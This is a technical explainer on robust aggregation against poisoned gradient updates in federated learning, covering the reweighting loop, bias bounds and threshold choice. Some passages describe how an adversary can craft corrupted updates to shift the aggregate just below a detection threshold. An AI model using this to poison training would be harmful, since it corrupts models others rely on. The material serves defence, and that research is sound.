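# Strong robust aggregators: averaging poisoned high-dimensional updates by repeated reweighting

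## The problem: averaging vectors when some are chosen by an adversary

A robust aggregator is a procedure for averaging a set of vectors when somebody may have tampered with some of them. The ordinary mean gives no protection, because an adversary who controls one vector can move the mean arbitrarily far. For single numbers, the median works well. Training a machine-learning model calls for robust averaging of vectors with millions or billions of coordinates, and with most extensions of the median to vectors, the error grows with the number of coordinates. Strong robust aggregators avoid this growth. Most of them start with equal weights, lower the weight of outlying vectors, and repeat until the weighted vectors no longer vary too much in any direction.

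### Where the averages come from

Training a neural network means adjusting its d parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its errors shrink. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, the trainer draws n data samples at each step and computes a gradient for each: a vector with one entry per parameter, pointing in the direction in which the error on that sample rises fastest. The trainer then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

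new w = old w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

Here w is the vector of parameters, gᵢ is the gradient of sample i, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

Federated learning uses the same formula but has clients compute the gradients. In each round, as *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a server sends the current model to its clients, each client computes a gradient on its own data and sends it back, and the server averages what it receives and takes the step. ("Byzantine" is a distributed computing term for a participant that may send anything.) The paper puts d for modern networks at more than 2³⁰, or over a billion. An *update* is any vector that goes into such an average, whether it comes from a client or from a single data sample.

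Suppose that 99 clients each send the value 1 in some coordinate, and that an attacker who controls the hundredth client wants the average to be −50. The attacker sends −5,099, since (99 − 5,099)/100 = −50. With n clients, the attacker can move the mean to any target vector t by sending n·t minus the sum of the other updates. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) point out in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that any linear combination of the updates, including one with fixed unequal weights, leaves the adversary in full control of the result.

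### The adversary

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, state the problem in the form that this literature commonly uses. There are n original vectors. An adversary reads all of them, picks up to εn, and replaces those with vectors of its own choosing. The aggregator f gets the resulting *received set* y₁, …, yₙ, with no mark on the replaced ones. The fraction ε is the *corruption rate*, and it has to stay below one half; at one half the adversary could build a mirror image of the clean data, and no test on the received set could separate the original from the copy. The *bias* is the damage done, as a Euclidean distance:

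bias = ‖f(y₁, …, yₙ) − mean of the clean vectors‖

A guarantee is an upper limit on this distance that holds for every choice the adversary could make.

The adversary also knows a lot. In the model of Choudhary and colleagues, it knows which aggregator the server runs and how much the clean vectors vary, and it adapts its vectors in every round of training. El Mhamdi and colleagues call their adversary omniscient but not omnipotent because it can read the state of every machine but can act only by submitting vectors through the workers it controls. Lee and colleagues hide only the server's random coin flips from the adversary and limit it to polynomial-time computation.

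The assumption that an adversary can choose some vectors outright is realistic for federated learning, where a malicious client chooses the update it sends. Lee and colleagues cite attacks that succeed with 5% of the clients. In centralised training, the attacker usually controls only some data samples and influences the gradients through them, so the assumption overstates the attacker's power. The guarantee still applies there, because a limit that holds against a stronger attacker also holds against a weaker one.

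The older standard in statistics is Huber's contamination model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Each vector is drawn from a mixture, (1 − ε)·D + ε·N, where D is the clean distribution and N is a noise distribution that the adversary chooses. This adversary must fix N before seeing any data, and it can only add vectors. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) explains that the replacing adversary can also see the actual samples and remove some of them.

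An adversary can shift the mean just by removing points. Deleting the largest tenth of a large Gaussian sample lowers the mean of the rest by about 0.2 standard deviations. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, prove that an adversary who inspects the sample and replaces points can imitate one who fixes the noise in advance, so guarantees against the first also hold against the second. Researchers use the names of these models loosely, though. Lee and colleagues describe their corruption as consistent with Huber's model while allowing an adaptive adversary, which Huber's model rules out.

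### Variance along a direction

Strong aggregators look for corruption by measuring how far the vectors spread along different directions. Take a unit vector v, which is simply a direction. The dot product v·y gives the position of y along v, like the shadow of a point on a ruler. The ordinary variance of those n shadows is the variance along v:

variance along v = (1/n) Σᵢ (v·(yᵢ − μ))² = vᵀCv, where C = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − μ)(yᵢ − μ)ᵀ

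Here μ is the mean and C is the d × d covariance matrix, which determines the variance along any direction. The direction with the largest variance is the leading eigenvector of C, and the variance along it is the largest eigenvalue. For the clean vectors alone, that eigenvalue is the *clean variance* σ², and σ is the clean standard deviation. If the vectors have unequal weights that sum to one, each weight replaces 1/n in both the mean and the covariance matrix. The resulting matrix is the *weighted covariance*, and its leading eigenvector is the *top direction*.

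In a two-dimensional example, 90 clean points form a round cloud about the origin, with variance 1 in every direction. An adversary adds ten points at a single spot, 5 units from the origin along the diagonal that runs up and to the right. The mean of all 100 points moves 0.5 units towards that spot. The variance of the full set is 0.9 perpendicular to the diagonal, about 2.0 along the horizontal and vertical axes, and 3.15 along the diagonal. The direction of greatest variance therefore points from the mean to the adversary's points.

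Someone who checked only the axes would also notice something odd in the plane, but not in high dimensions. If there are enough vectors to fill out a round cloud in a million dimensions, and the pile is 100 units out along the diagonal, it is only 0.1 units out in each coordinate. The mean moves by 10 units. The pile adds 900 to the variance along the diagonal but only 0.0009 along each axis.

A large variance along the top direction is a warning, but the mean may still be accurate. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, observe that an adversary can inflate the variance along a line as much as it likes, without moving the mean, by placing two corrupted points far out on opposite sides of the mean.

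### Why the clean variance needs a limit, and the √ε floor

Suppose an aggregator receives 100 numbers, of which 90 equal 0 and 10 equal some large L. If all the originals were 0 and the adversary changed ten of them, the clean mean is 0. If the adversary changed nothing, the clean mean is L/10. The aggregator must give the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it is wrong by at least L/20. Without a limit on L, the error is unlimited too. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) make the same point in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* with a family of distributions in which a fraction ε of the samples carries all the information about the mean, and the adversary deletes exactly those samples.

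Some assumption about the clean vectors is therefore unavoidable, and a limit on their variance is about the mildest that works. In the second case above the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × L², so a clean variance of at most σ² forces L down to σ/0.3, or about 3.3σ. The two possible means then lie σ/3 apart, and the error that no aggregator can avoid is σ/6. For a general corruption rate the gap between the two means is

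σ · √(ε/(1 − ε)),

which for small ε is close to √ε·σ. Nothing in the argument depends on n, so collecting more vectors doesn't lower this floor.

Choudhary and colleagues measure bias from the mean of all n original vectors, including those the adversary later replaced, while Lee and colleagues measure it from the mean of the untouched vectors. Removing a fraction ε of the originals can shift their mean by at most σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), so the choice of definition affects constants but not the order of the bias.

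Stronger assumptions about the clean vectors lower the error floor because they limit how far out a small fraction of those vectors can lie. Diakonikolas and Kane give the floors for Gaussian data, for data with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and for data assumed only to have bounded variance. Lai and colleagues cover data with a bounded fourth moment, which is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean along each direction.

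| Assumption on the clean vectors | Order of the smallest possible bias | Value at ε = 0.01, constants dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ε·σ | 0.01σ |
| Gaussian-like tails | ε√(log(1/ε))·σ | 0.02σ |
| Limited fourth moment | ε^(3/4)·σ | 0.03σ |
| Limited variance only | √ε·σ | 0.1σ |

Gradients from a real training run are not guaranteed to have Gaussian tails, so the last row is the safest one to plan with. Choudhary and colleagues assume that the server knows σ², while Lee and colleagues assume only that the variance is finite and that the clean vectors are stable, which means roughly that dropping a few of them hardly moves their mean.

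### Weak and strong aggregators

The obvious fix is to apply a robust one-dimensional method to each coordinate. The coordinate-wise median takes the median in each coordinate. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. In any single coordinate, these methods are about as accurate as any method can be. Choudhary and colleagues give a worst-case error on the order of √ε times that coordinate's standard deviation.

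The trouble comes from adding up. The same corrupted vectors can be extreme in every coordinate at once, and an error of e in each of d coordinates makes an error vector of length

√(e² + e² + … + e²) = e·√d.

When d = 1,000,000 and a tenth of the vectors are corrupted, √d is 1,000 and √ε is about 0.32. If every coordinate varies as much as σ allows, the coordinate-wise methods can end up 316σ from the clean mean, ignoring constants. The floor is on the order of 0.32σ.

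A vector this far off is hard to spot by its distance from the others, because deviations across many coordinates add up to a large distance for clean vectors too. In a round cloud, a clean vector deviates by about σ in each of its million coordinates, which puts it about 1,000σ from the mean. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an attack that exploits this by placing all the corrupted vectors at that same distance in one direction. If a tenth of the vectors are corrupted, the plain mean shifts by 100σ, even though no corrupted vector is farther out than a typical clean one. El Mhamdi and colleagues trace a similar weakness to the distance measure itself, which can't distinguish two vectors that disagree slightly in every coordinate from two that disagree enormously in one.

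The geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the vectors, still fails even though it does not work coordinate by coordinate. Lai and colleagues prove this with clean vectors drawn from a Gaussian that has no spread in the first coordinate and unit variance in all the others, plus corrupted vectors placed far out along the first coordinate. At the median, the pulls of all the vectors must balance. Each corrupted vector pulls with strength 1 along the first coordinate. Each clean vector is about √d away in a direction nearly perpendicular to that coordinate, so when the median has moved a distance t, the clean vector pulls it back with strength only t/√(t² + d). The pulls balance when (1 − ε)·t/√(t² + d) = ε, which gives t ≈ 112 for a corrupted fraction ε = 0.1 and d = 1,000,000.

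A *weak* aggregator is one whose worst-case bias bound grows like √d. Choudhary and colleagues list the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median as weak, with bounds of order √(εd)·σ up to logarithmic factors. For Gaussian data, the medians have a bias of order ε√d, which shrinks faster as ε decreases but still grows like √d. A *strong* aggregator has a bound of order √ε·σ, which does not depend on d.

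The error bound is in units of σ, and Choudhary and colleagues note that σ may itself depend on d. If all the coordinates rise and fall together, the clean variance is d times the variance of a single coordinate, so a bound of √ε·σ still grows with the dimension. A strong aggregator removes only the extra factor on top of the clean vectors' own spread.

### From the Tukey median to 2016

Statisticians have had a strong aggregator since 1975. John Tukey proposed to measure how deep a point θ lies inside a set of vectors:

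depth(θ) = the minimum, over all unit vectors v, of the fraction of vectors with v·yᵢ ≤ v·θ

The depth of a point θ is the smallest share of the vectors that falls on one side of any hyperplane through θ. The Tukey median is the deepest point, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median. Because it has to be central in every direction, errors can't accumulate across coordinates. For Gaussian data with unit variance in every direction, Kamath gives its error as at most of order √(d/n) + ε. The first term is the ordinary sampling error, the distance between a sample's mean and the mean of its underlying distribution, which is present even without an adversary. The second term comes from the corruption and does not depend on the dimension d.

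The Tukey median is NP-hard to compute, so nobody knows an algorithm that finds it in time polynomial in the dimension d, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related estimator that checks only a finite grid of directions, but the number of directions is exponential in d. If that number were 2^d, fifty dimensions would require about 10¹⁵ directions. Huber complained in 1997 that the robust methods of the day seemed unusable even for a regression with a 2000 by 50 matrix. According to Kamath, every method before 2016 had either a running time exponential in the dimension or an error polynomial in it.

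Two groups independently overcame this problem in 2016. Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart gave the first polynomial-time algorithms whose error does not depend on the dimension. For Gaussian data with known covariance, the error due to corruption is of order ε√(log(1/ε)), slightly above the lower bound. One of their methods filters out suspicious vectors, and the other finds weights by convex programming. Both rely on the observation that corrupted vectors can move the mean far only if they also raise the variance along some direction.

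Lai, Rao and Vempala's algorithm first removes far-off points or reduces their weight. It then uses the plain mean in the half of the directions with the least variance, where the mean is accurate enough, and repeats the process in the other half. When one dimension is left, it takes the median, or a trimmed mean if the data are not Gaussian. The algorithm's error includes a factor of √(log d), which is about 3.7 for a million coordinates, compared with 1,000 for the geometric median.

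The Tukey median is hard to compute for arbitrary sets of points. Both results are consistent with this because the new algorithms assume that the clean vectors come from a well-behaved distribution.

A Gaussian assumption is of little use for gradients. A year later, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) removed it by showing that filtering reaches a bias of order √ε·σ when the clean distribution is assumed only to have bounded variance. This requires a number of vectors of order (d/ε)·log d. The bias is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

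## The reweighting loop, and why small variance makes the mean safe

Filtering and most later polynomial-time strong aggregators run the same reweighting loop and differ in how they lower the weights. They all rely on the geometric fact that two weightings of the same vectors have means that lie close together if the weightings overlap heavily and both have small variance in every direction.

### The loop

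The server needs the received vectors y₁, …, yₙ, the corruption rate ε, the clean variance σ² and a threshold ξ = kσ², where k is a constant such as 9.

1. Give every vector the weight wᵢ = 1/n.
2. Compute the weighted mean μ = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ and the weighted covariance C = Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − μ)(yᵢ − μ)ᵀ.
3. Find the largest eigenvalue λ of C and its eigenvector v, the top direction.
4. If λ ≤ ξ, stop and return μ.
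5. Otherwise, compute the outlier score of each vector, τᵢ = (v·(yᵢ − μ))².
6. Lower the weights of vectors with high scores, rescale the weights so that they sum to one, and go back to step 2.

Filtering and the no-regret rule implement step 6 differently. The sum-of-squares rule solves for all the weights in one convex program, so it needs only one pass.

The scores and the eigenvalue are two views of the same quantity, because the weighted average of the scores is the variance along v:

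Σᵢ wᵢτᵢ = λ

A failed check therefore means the average score is too high, and wᵢτᵢ/λ is vector i's share of the excess.

Choudhary and colleagues' pseudocode for this loop has a notational error. Their reweighting step returns scaled vectors cᵢ·yᵢ, whose weights cᵢ already sum to one, but the outer loop then divides the sum by n. Taken literally, this divides the mean by an extra factor of n, so the output should be read as Σᵢ cᵢyᵢ and the covariance as the weighted covariance.

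### A running example

We can follow the loop by hand with 100 vectors, using only their positions along one direction. The 90 clean vectors have mean 0 and variance 1, the corruption rate is 0.1, and the threshold is 9.

| Vectors | Position | Outlier score in round 1 | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 clean | −1 | 6.25 | 11.9% |
| 45 clean | +1 | 0.25 | 0.5% |
| 5 corrupted | 10 | 72.25 | 15.3% |
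| 5 corrupted | 20 | 342.25 | 72.4% |

With equal weights, the clean vectors cancel and the mean is (5·10 + 5·20)/100 = 1.5. The average squared position is 25.9, so the variance is 25.9 − 1.5² = 23.65, which is well over 9, so the check fails.

The corrupted vectors are a tenth of the total but account for almost 88% of the variance. The scores are still crude at this stage, because the server measures them from a mean the adversary has already moved. A clean vector at −1 scores 25 times as much as one at +1, although both are equally far from the clean mean.

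### From small variance to a small error

Diakonikolas and Kane give a short argument that a large error in the mean implies a large variance. If a fraction ε of the vectors moves the mean by a distance a, those vectors must lie a/ε from the clean mean on average. They then contribute at least ε·(a/ε)² = a²/ε to the average squared distance from the clean mean. In the running example, a is 1.5 and ε is 0.1, so the corrupted vectors must lie 15 units out on average and contribute at least 22.5. They do lie 15 units out on average, and they contribute 25.

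The exact version compares two weightings p and q of the same vectors, each summing to one. Let p have top variance σ² and q have top variance λ. Their overlap is Σᵢ min(pᵢ, qᵢ), and δ is the fraction by which it falls short of one. Then

‖mean of p − mean of q‖ ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ)) · (σ + √λ).

For the proof, take the part that p and q share, rescale it to sum to one, and call it r. The weighting p is then a mixture: a fraction 1 − δ of it is r, and a fraction δ is a remainder s. Let a be the distance from the mean of p to the mean of r, and look only at positions along the line through those two means. The mean of r lies a distance a to one side of the mean of p. For the mixture to balance, the mean of s must lie a(1 − δ)/δ to the other side. These two displacements alone force a certain variance on p:

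σ² ≥ (1 − δ)·a² + δ·(a(1 − δ)/δ)² = a²·(1 − δ)/δ

Rearranging gives a ≤ σ√(δ/(1 − δ)). The same argument applied to q shows that the mean of r is within √λ·√(δ/(1 − δ)) of the mean of q. Adding the distances from the mean of r to the means of p and q gives the bound.

The dimension d does not appear in this proof because the top eigenvalue bounds the variance in every direction, including along the line through the two means.

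### The weight cap

Small variance isn't enough without the overlap. In the running example, the server could put all the weight on the five vectors at 20. The variance would then be zero, so the check would pass and the server would return 20.

The weight cap rules this out by limiting each vector to 1/((1 − ε)n) of the total weight. In the example the limit is 1/90, so the five vectors at 20 can hold at most 5.6% between them. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) describes each capped weighting as an average of simple weightings that delete εn vectors and treat the rest equally. The cap therefore lets the server delete at most εn vectors in total, whole or in fractions.

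To turn the cap into an overlap, let p give equal weight to the (1 − ε)n untouched clean vectors, which puts each of them exactly at the cap. Let q be the server's weighting. On a clean vector, q can't exceed p, so the overlap is simply the total weight that the server gives to clean vectors. The εn corrupted vectors hold at most

εn · 1/((1 − ε)n) = ε/(1 − ε),

and so δ ≤ ε/(1 − ε). Putting this into the bound on the means gives, for any capped weighting that passes the check,

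bias ≤ √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) · (σ + √ξ).

For ε = 0.1 and ξ = 9σ², the bound is √0.125 · 4σ, or about 1.41σ. With the same threshold, it is 0.40σ at a corruption rate of 1%, 0.94σ at 5%, 2.3σ at 20% and 5.7σ at 40%, and it becomes infinite at 50%.

This bias is measured from the mean of the untouched vectors. Measured from the mean of all n originals, it rises from 1.41σ to about 1.77σ, because the two means can differ by σ/3 and the untouched vectors can have a slightly larger variance than the full set. Diakonikolas and Kane compare the server's weighting with the full original set directly and get a mismatch of at most 2ε/(1 − ε).

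The 1.41σ bound can't be improved without further assumptions about the weighting. Suppose 80 clean vectors sit at 0 and ten at −3.18σ, and the adversary puts ten corrupted vectors at 9.55σ. A server that deleted the ten clean vectors at −3.18σ and kept the corrupted ones would stay within the cap, measure a variance of exactly 9σ², and return a mean 1.41σ from the clean one. A reasonable rule wouldn't delete those clean vectors, since the corrupted ones have higher scores. In the running example, deleting only the five vectors at 20 brings the variance down to 5.9 and the mean to 0.53. The check passes with half of the corrupted vectors still in the average, and the error is well inside the bound.

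A weighting that passes always exists, because equal weights on the untouched clean vectors respect the cap and have variance σ². The server can't identify those vectors, but it doesn't need to, because the bound holds for any capped weighting with small enough variance. Diakonikolas and Kane note that searching through the capped weightings until one passes is already an algorithm, though it is too slow to be practical.

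### What stability adds

Because the overlap bound assumes only that the clean vectors have bounded variance, it never falls below the order of √ε·σ, however strict the threshold.

Diakonikolas and Kane get a sharper bound for clean vectors that are stable. Their definition is for data whose variance should be 1 in every direction. A set is stable with radius r if, after the deletion of any fraction of its vectors up to ε, two things hold along every direction:

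- the mean of the remaining vectors is within r of the true mean;
- their average squared distance from the true mean is within r²/ε of 1.

If an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of such a set, and the top eigenvalue of the resulting covariance is at most 1 + x, the mean is off by an amount of order r + √(εx). Only the excess variance x enters this bound, whereas the overlap bound uses the full variance. The proof needs just the lower limit on the variance. The untouched vectors still contribute a variance of nearly 1 in every direction, so the corrupted ones can add little before the top eigenvalue exceeds 1 + x.

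For Gaussian data, the radius r is of order ε√(log(1/ε)). With ε = 0.01, a threshold of 1.05 and constants dropped, the sharper bound is about 0.04, compared with about 0.2 for the overlap bound. However, the sharper bound requires knowing the clean variance in every direction to within a few per cent, which is hard to do for gradients. With only an upper limit on the variance, r is of order √ε and the sharper bound loses its advantage.

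Stability also makes the proofs reusable. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2020) lists convex programming, iterative filtering and first-order methods (which adjust the weights by small downhill steps) as techniques known to succeed on stable sets. A proof that a kind of data yields stable sets therefore gives a guarantee for all of these techniques.

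### What a reweighting rule has to do

The rule in step 6 must remove little total weight from the clean vectors and finish in a bounded number of rounds.

Every practical rule removes some weight from clean vectors, because the server can't tell a clean outlier from a corrupted one. The corrupted vectors start with a total weight of ε. If the rule always removes at least as much weight from them as from the clean vectors, the clean vectors lose at most ε over the whole run, measured before any rescaling.

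That is enough to preserve the overlap, even if the rule never enforces the cap. If the rule has removed a total weight of at most ε, rescaling multiplies each weight by at most 1/(1 − ε). No weight started above 1/n, so all of them stay within the cap. If the rule has removed more than ε, rescaling multiplies each weight by more than 1/(1 − ε). The clean vectors had a total weight of at least 1 − 2ε before rescaling, so the overlap is at least (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε). In both cases δ ≤ ε/(1 − ε), as before, so the bias bound is unchanged.

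The outlier scores make such a rule possible. Under the weight cap, the clean vectors contribute at most their average score to the sum Σᵢ wᵢτᵢ. That average equals their variance along v plus the squared distance along v between the clean mean and the weighted mean. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 9σ², the variance is at most σ² and, by the bound just proved, the squared distance is at most 2σ². The clean vectors therefore contribute at most 3σ² of the total 9σ², and the corrupted vectors contribute at least two thirds. This guaranteed share rises as λ grows. In the running example, the corrupted vectors contribute 88%. Diakonikolas and Kane use the same proportion as a target for filters that delete whole vectors, where at most a third of the deleted vectors should be clean.

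A rule can guarantee that the loop ends by taking steps large enough to reduce at least one more weight to zero in every round. Each vector whose weight reaches zero accounts for 1/n of the removed weight, so if the rule removes at most 2ε in total, at most 2εn vectors can reach zero and the loop ends within 2εn rounds. That is 20 rounds in the running example and 400 for a server with 1,000 clients and a corruption rate of 20%. The pseudocode of Choudhary and colleagues enforces this limit by returning the current mean after 2εn rounds, even if the check has not passed. In that case the variance does not certify the mean, so its accuracy depends entirely on the proof for the particular rule.

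The search for good weights can also get stuck at a false minimum, because the weighted mean moves whenever the weights change. If the centre were fixed, the variance along any direction would be a linear function of the weights, and minimising the top variance would be a convex problem with no false minima. Oliveira and colleagues point out that the moving mean makes the problem non-convex, but they prove that several simple reweighting methods still succeed as long as the fraction that the server may trim is below one third.

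Above that limit, reweighting can get stuck at an unsafe answer. Suppose the corruption rate is 0.4, with 60 clean vectors at 0 and 40 corrupted ones at a distant point L. The cap allows the corrupted vectors to hold 40/60 of the weight. If they hold a fraction p, the variance is p(1 − p)L², which is 0.22L² at p = 2/3 and rises to 0.25L² at p = 1/2. Moving a little weight back to the clean vectors raises the variance, so a method that takes only small steps that lower it will stay at p = 2/3 however large L is. The check still fails there, so the server can detect that the answer is unsafe, but it can't reach a safe one. Below a corruption rate of one third, the cap keeps the corrupted vectors under half of the total weight, so the method can't get stuck this way.

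### Why the server recomputes the top direction

An adversary can spread its vectors over several directions. Suppose 90 clean vectors form a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction. Five corrupted vectors lie 20 units from the cloud's center along one axis, and five more lie 15 units from it along a perpendicular axis. The top eigenvalue is about 20, and the top direction is within about 5 degrees of the first axis. In the top direction, the corrupted vectors on the first axis have scores of about 360, while those on the second have scores of about 5. If the cloud is Gaussian, around eight of the clean vectors score higher than the corrupted vectors on the second axis.

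No rule based on these scores can deal with the second group. Once the server has removed the first group, the variance along the old direction is about 1, so a server that checked only that direction would stop, even though the variance along the second axis is still 12.2. Recomputing the leading eigenvector finds that axis, and the five vectors on it now have the highest scores. The filter in *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) therefore recomputes the leading eigenvector of the remaining points in every iteration.

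Recomputing matters even when all the corrupted vectors lie along one line, because the mean moves. In the running example, a clean vector at −1 scores 6.25 only because the first mean is 1.5. As the server reduces the weight of the corrupted vectors, the mean moves back towards 0 and the scores of the two clean groups get closer to each other.

Corrupted vectors that spread out enough may never trigger the check, but then they do limited harm. If ten corrupted vectors join the same cloud of 90, each 28 units out along its own perpendicular axis, the variance they add brings the top eigenvalue to only 8.7. The check passes at a threshold of 9, and the mean is off by 0.89. If all ten lay 28 units out along one axis, the mean would be off by 2.8, but the variance along that axis would be 71, well above the threshold. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that, in general, the server needs to catch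 only the outliers that push the mean in roughly the same direction.

Some algorithms score the vectors along several directions at once. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) uses the score ‖U(x − b)‖² for a vector x, where b is a centre and U is a matrix. A vector can then score highly by being far from b along any direction that U weights heavily enough.

### The loop inside gradient descent

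The overlap proof concerns one fixed set of vectors and uses no probability, so it still applies in training, where the clean gradients are not independent draws. From the second round on, they depend on parameters that the server computed from earlier averages, which the adversary influenced.

*Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (Su and Xu, 2019) applies a version of the loop, taken from earlier work by Steinhardt and others, to gradients from m workers in each round of training. The loop finds the scores by solving a convex program, which replaces the single top direction with a blend of directions and gives each vector its own centre. It then multiplies each vector's weight by 1 − τᵢ/τₘₐₓ, where τᵢ is the vector's score and τₘₐₓ is the highest score, and drops any vector that has lost half of its original weight. When the weighted sum of the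 scores is at most 8mσ², the loop stops and returns the unweighted mean of the remaining vectors. For corruption rates ε up to one quarter, the distance between this result and the mean of all the original gradients is at most of order √ε·σ.

This bound holds in a given round only if the clean variance is then at most σ². Su and Xu therefore prove a limit on the clean variance that holds simultaneously for every parameter vector training could reach. They assume that the average loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single minimum) and that the gradients have tails only moderately heavier than a Gaussian's. Their proof also requires the total number of data points to be at least of order d², up to logarithmic factors. For a model with a million parameters, that is about a trillion data points. If the changes in the gradients as the parameters vary have Gaussian-like tails,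 order d data points are enough.

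## Choosing the threshold, the corruption rate and the number of vectors

The proofs for the reweighting loop assume that the clean variance σ² and the corruption rate ε are known. In practice, the server usually has to guess both, and it can use only as many vectors as there are clients in the round. A bad guess can give a worse result than the plain mean.

### The threshold

Published values of k, the constant in the threshold ξ = kσ², range from √20 (about 4.5) to 9. Diakonikolas and colleagues chose 9 in 2017 for data with bounded variance. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of filtering and the no-regret rule on image classifiers. According to Choudhary and colleagues, the implementation used in that paper set k to √20.

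When the variance exceeds the threshold, corrupted vectors are certain to account for most of it only if the threshold is high enough. With ε = 0.1, the clean vectors' share is at most a third at a threshold of 9σ², but it can reach just under half at √20·σ². Below about 4.4σ², the upper bound on their share exceeds one half, and a rule that removes weight in proportion to the outlier scores might then remove more weight from the clean vectors than from the corrupted ones. By the same calculation, k = 9 is high enough only for corruption rates up to about 15%.

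A different proof gives a constant that depends on the corruption rate. For filtering with plenty of vectors, Zhu and colleagues use

k = 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)²,

which is 2.8 at ε = 0.1, 4.4 at 0.2, 8.75 at 0.3 and 30 at 0.4. By this formula, the published range suits corruption rates of roughly 20% to 30%.

If the threshold is lower than the variance of the clean vectors, the check fails even when nobody has attacked. The loop then removes clean vectors until the variance of the rest no longer exceeds the threshold. For example, if the clean vectors are Gaussian along some direction and the threshold is half their variance, cutting both tails until the check passes removes 16% of the vectors. The loop then moves on to the next direction and removes more. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, warn of this continuous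 pruning and consider it potentially more harmful than a threshold that is too high.

Removing both tails of a symmetric distribution equally doesn't change its mean, but real data often include small groups on one side, and removing these shifts the mean. Diakonikolas and colleagues ran a related filter on genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, to which they had added noise. The filter removed most of the noise but also some of the real data, especially from people in Eastern Europe and in Turkey, which had only four people in the dataset.

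A threshold that is too high gives no such sign of trouble. The check passes in the first round and the server returns the plain mean, corrupted vectors included. To see how much damage this allows, put all εn corrupted vectors at one point, a distance a from the mean of the untouched clean vectors. If the clean vectors have variance σ² along the line to that point, the variance of the whole set along it is

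(1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)a².

Setting this equal to kσ² gives the largest a that still passes the check. The mean moves by εa, so

bias = √(ε(k − 1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · σ.

For ε = 0.1 and k = 9, the adversary can place its vectors 9.5σ from the clean mean and shift the mean by 0.95σ. With k = √20, the distance is 6.3σ and the shift is 0.63σ. The adversary does best by putting all its vectors at a single point, because spreading them out adds variance without moving the mean. Choudhary and colleagues base an attack on this arrangement, and their slightly more conservative formula gives shifts of 0.94σ and 0.62σ. Along a direction in which the clean vectors hardly vary, the adversary can shift the mean slightly more, by up to 1.0σ at k = 9.

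| Corruption rate | Bias at k = √20 | Bias at k = 9 | Bias at k = 9 if the server's σ² is four times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19σ | 0.28σ | 0.59σ |
| 5% | 0.43σ | 0.65σ | 1.36σ |
| 10% | 0.63σ | 0.95σ | 1.97σ |
| 20% | 0.96σ | 1.43σ | 2.97σ |

The constant k also serves as a safety margin against underestimating σ. At k = 9, the server can underestimate the clean standard deviation by a factor of three before clean data start to fail the check. At k = √20, the factor is 2.1.

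The cut-off for deleting a vector needs tuning as well. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a naive implementation of their 2016 algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic scenarios, because many of its steps were too conservative. They now adjust the cut-off by binary search until the filter discards between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points. This drastically improved accuracy in their tests, but a filter with a quota can discard clean points to meet it if the check fails for a reason other than an attack.

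### The clean variance

A server with some clean data can measure σ² directly. It computes the updates that the clean samples produce under the current model and takes the top eigenvalue of the updates' covariance matrix. Choudhary and colleagues suggest doing this with a small unpoisoned sample.

The server needs the variance of the updates that clients send, which can be much smaller than the variance of single-sample gradients. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, each client averages the gradients of b samples and multiplies the average by the learning rate η. If single-sample gradients have variance s², the updates have variance η²s²/b. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the appropriate threshold to a quarter.

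Even a good measurement goes out of date as the parameters change. Su and Xu prove a single variance bound that holds for all parameter vectors, while Zhu and colleagues assume one. A threshold based on that bound has to suit the noisiest stage of training, so it is too high for the other stages. A bias of about √(εξ) can pass the check, so with a fixed ξ the adversary can push the mean as far late in training as at the start, even if the clean gradients have shrunk.

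Experiments have mostly used fixed constants. Zhu and colleagues set the variance to 10⁻⁵ for most attacks, with a learning rate of 0.001, and to 10⁻⁴ for an attack on a pre-trained model, with a learning rate of 0.1. A hundredfold increase in the learning rate would by itself raise the variance by a factor of 10,000, but they raised it only by a factor of ten. Although a pre-trained model may well have much smaller gradients, it would be a coincidence if these offset the higher learning rate by exactly the right amount. Choudhary and colleagues kept 10⁻⁵ for models with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01.

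Lee and colleagues object that a trainer may have no clean samples. Even a trainer who has some would first need to train on them to find the variance at each step. Lee and colleagues' algorithm uses no threshold and stops when a convergence check is met.

Another option is to estimate the variance from the received vectors. Anderson and Phillips average the squared distances of all the vectors from their mean and divide by d, which gives the average variance per coordinate. If a tenth of the vectors form a tight cluster as far from the centre as a typical clean vector, the estimate barely changes. If the cluster is ten times farther out, the estimate is about ten times too high, but a simple filter on distance would catch vectors that far away. Anderson and Phillips rejected a more robust estimate proposed by Lai and colleagues because it was often much too low, which made filtering fail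 catastrophically.

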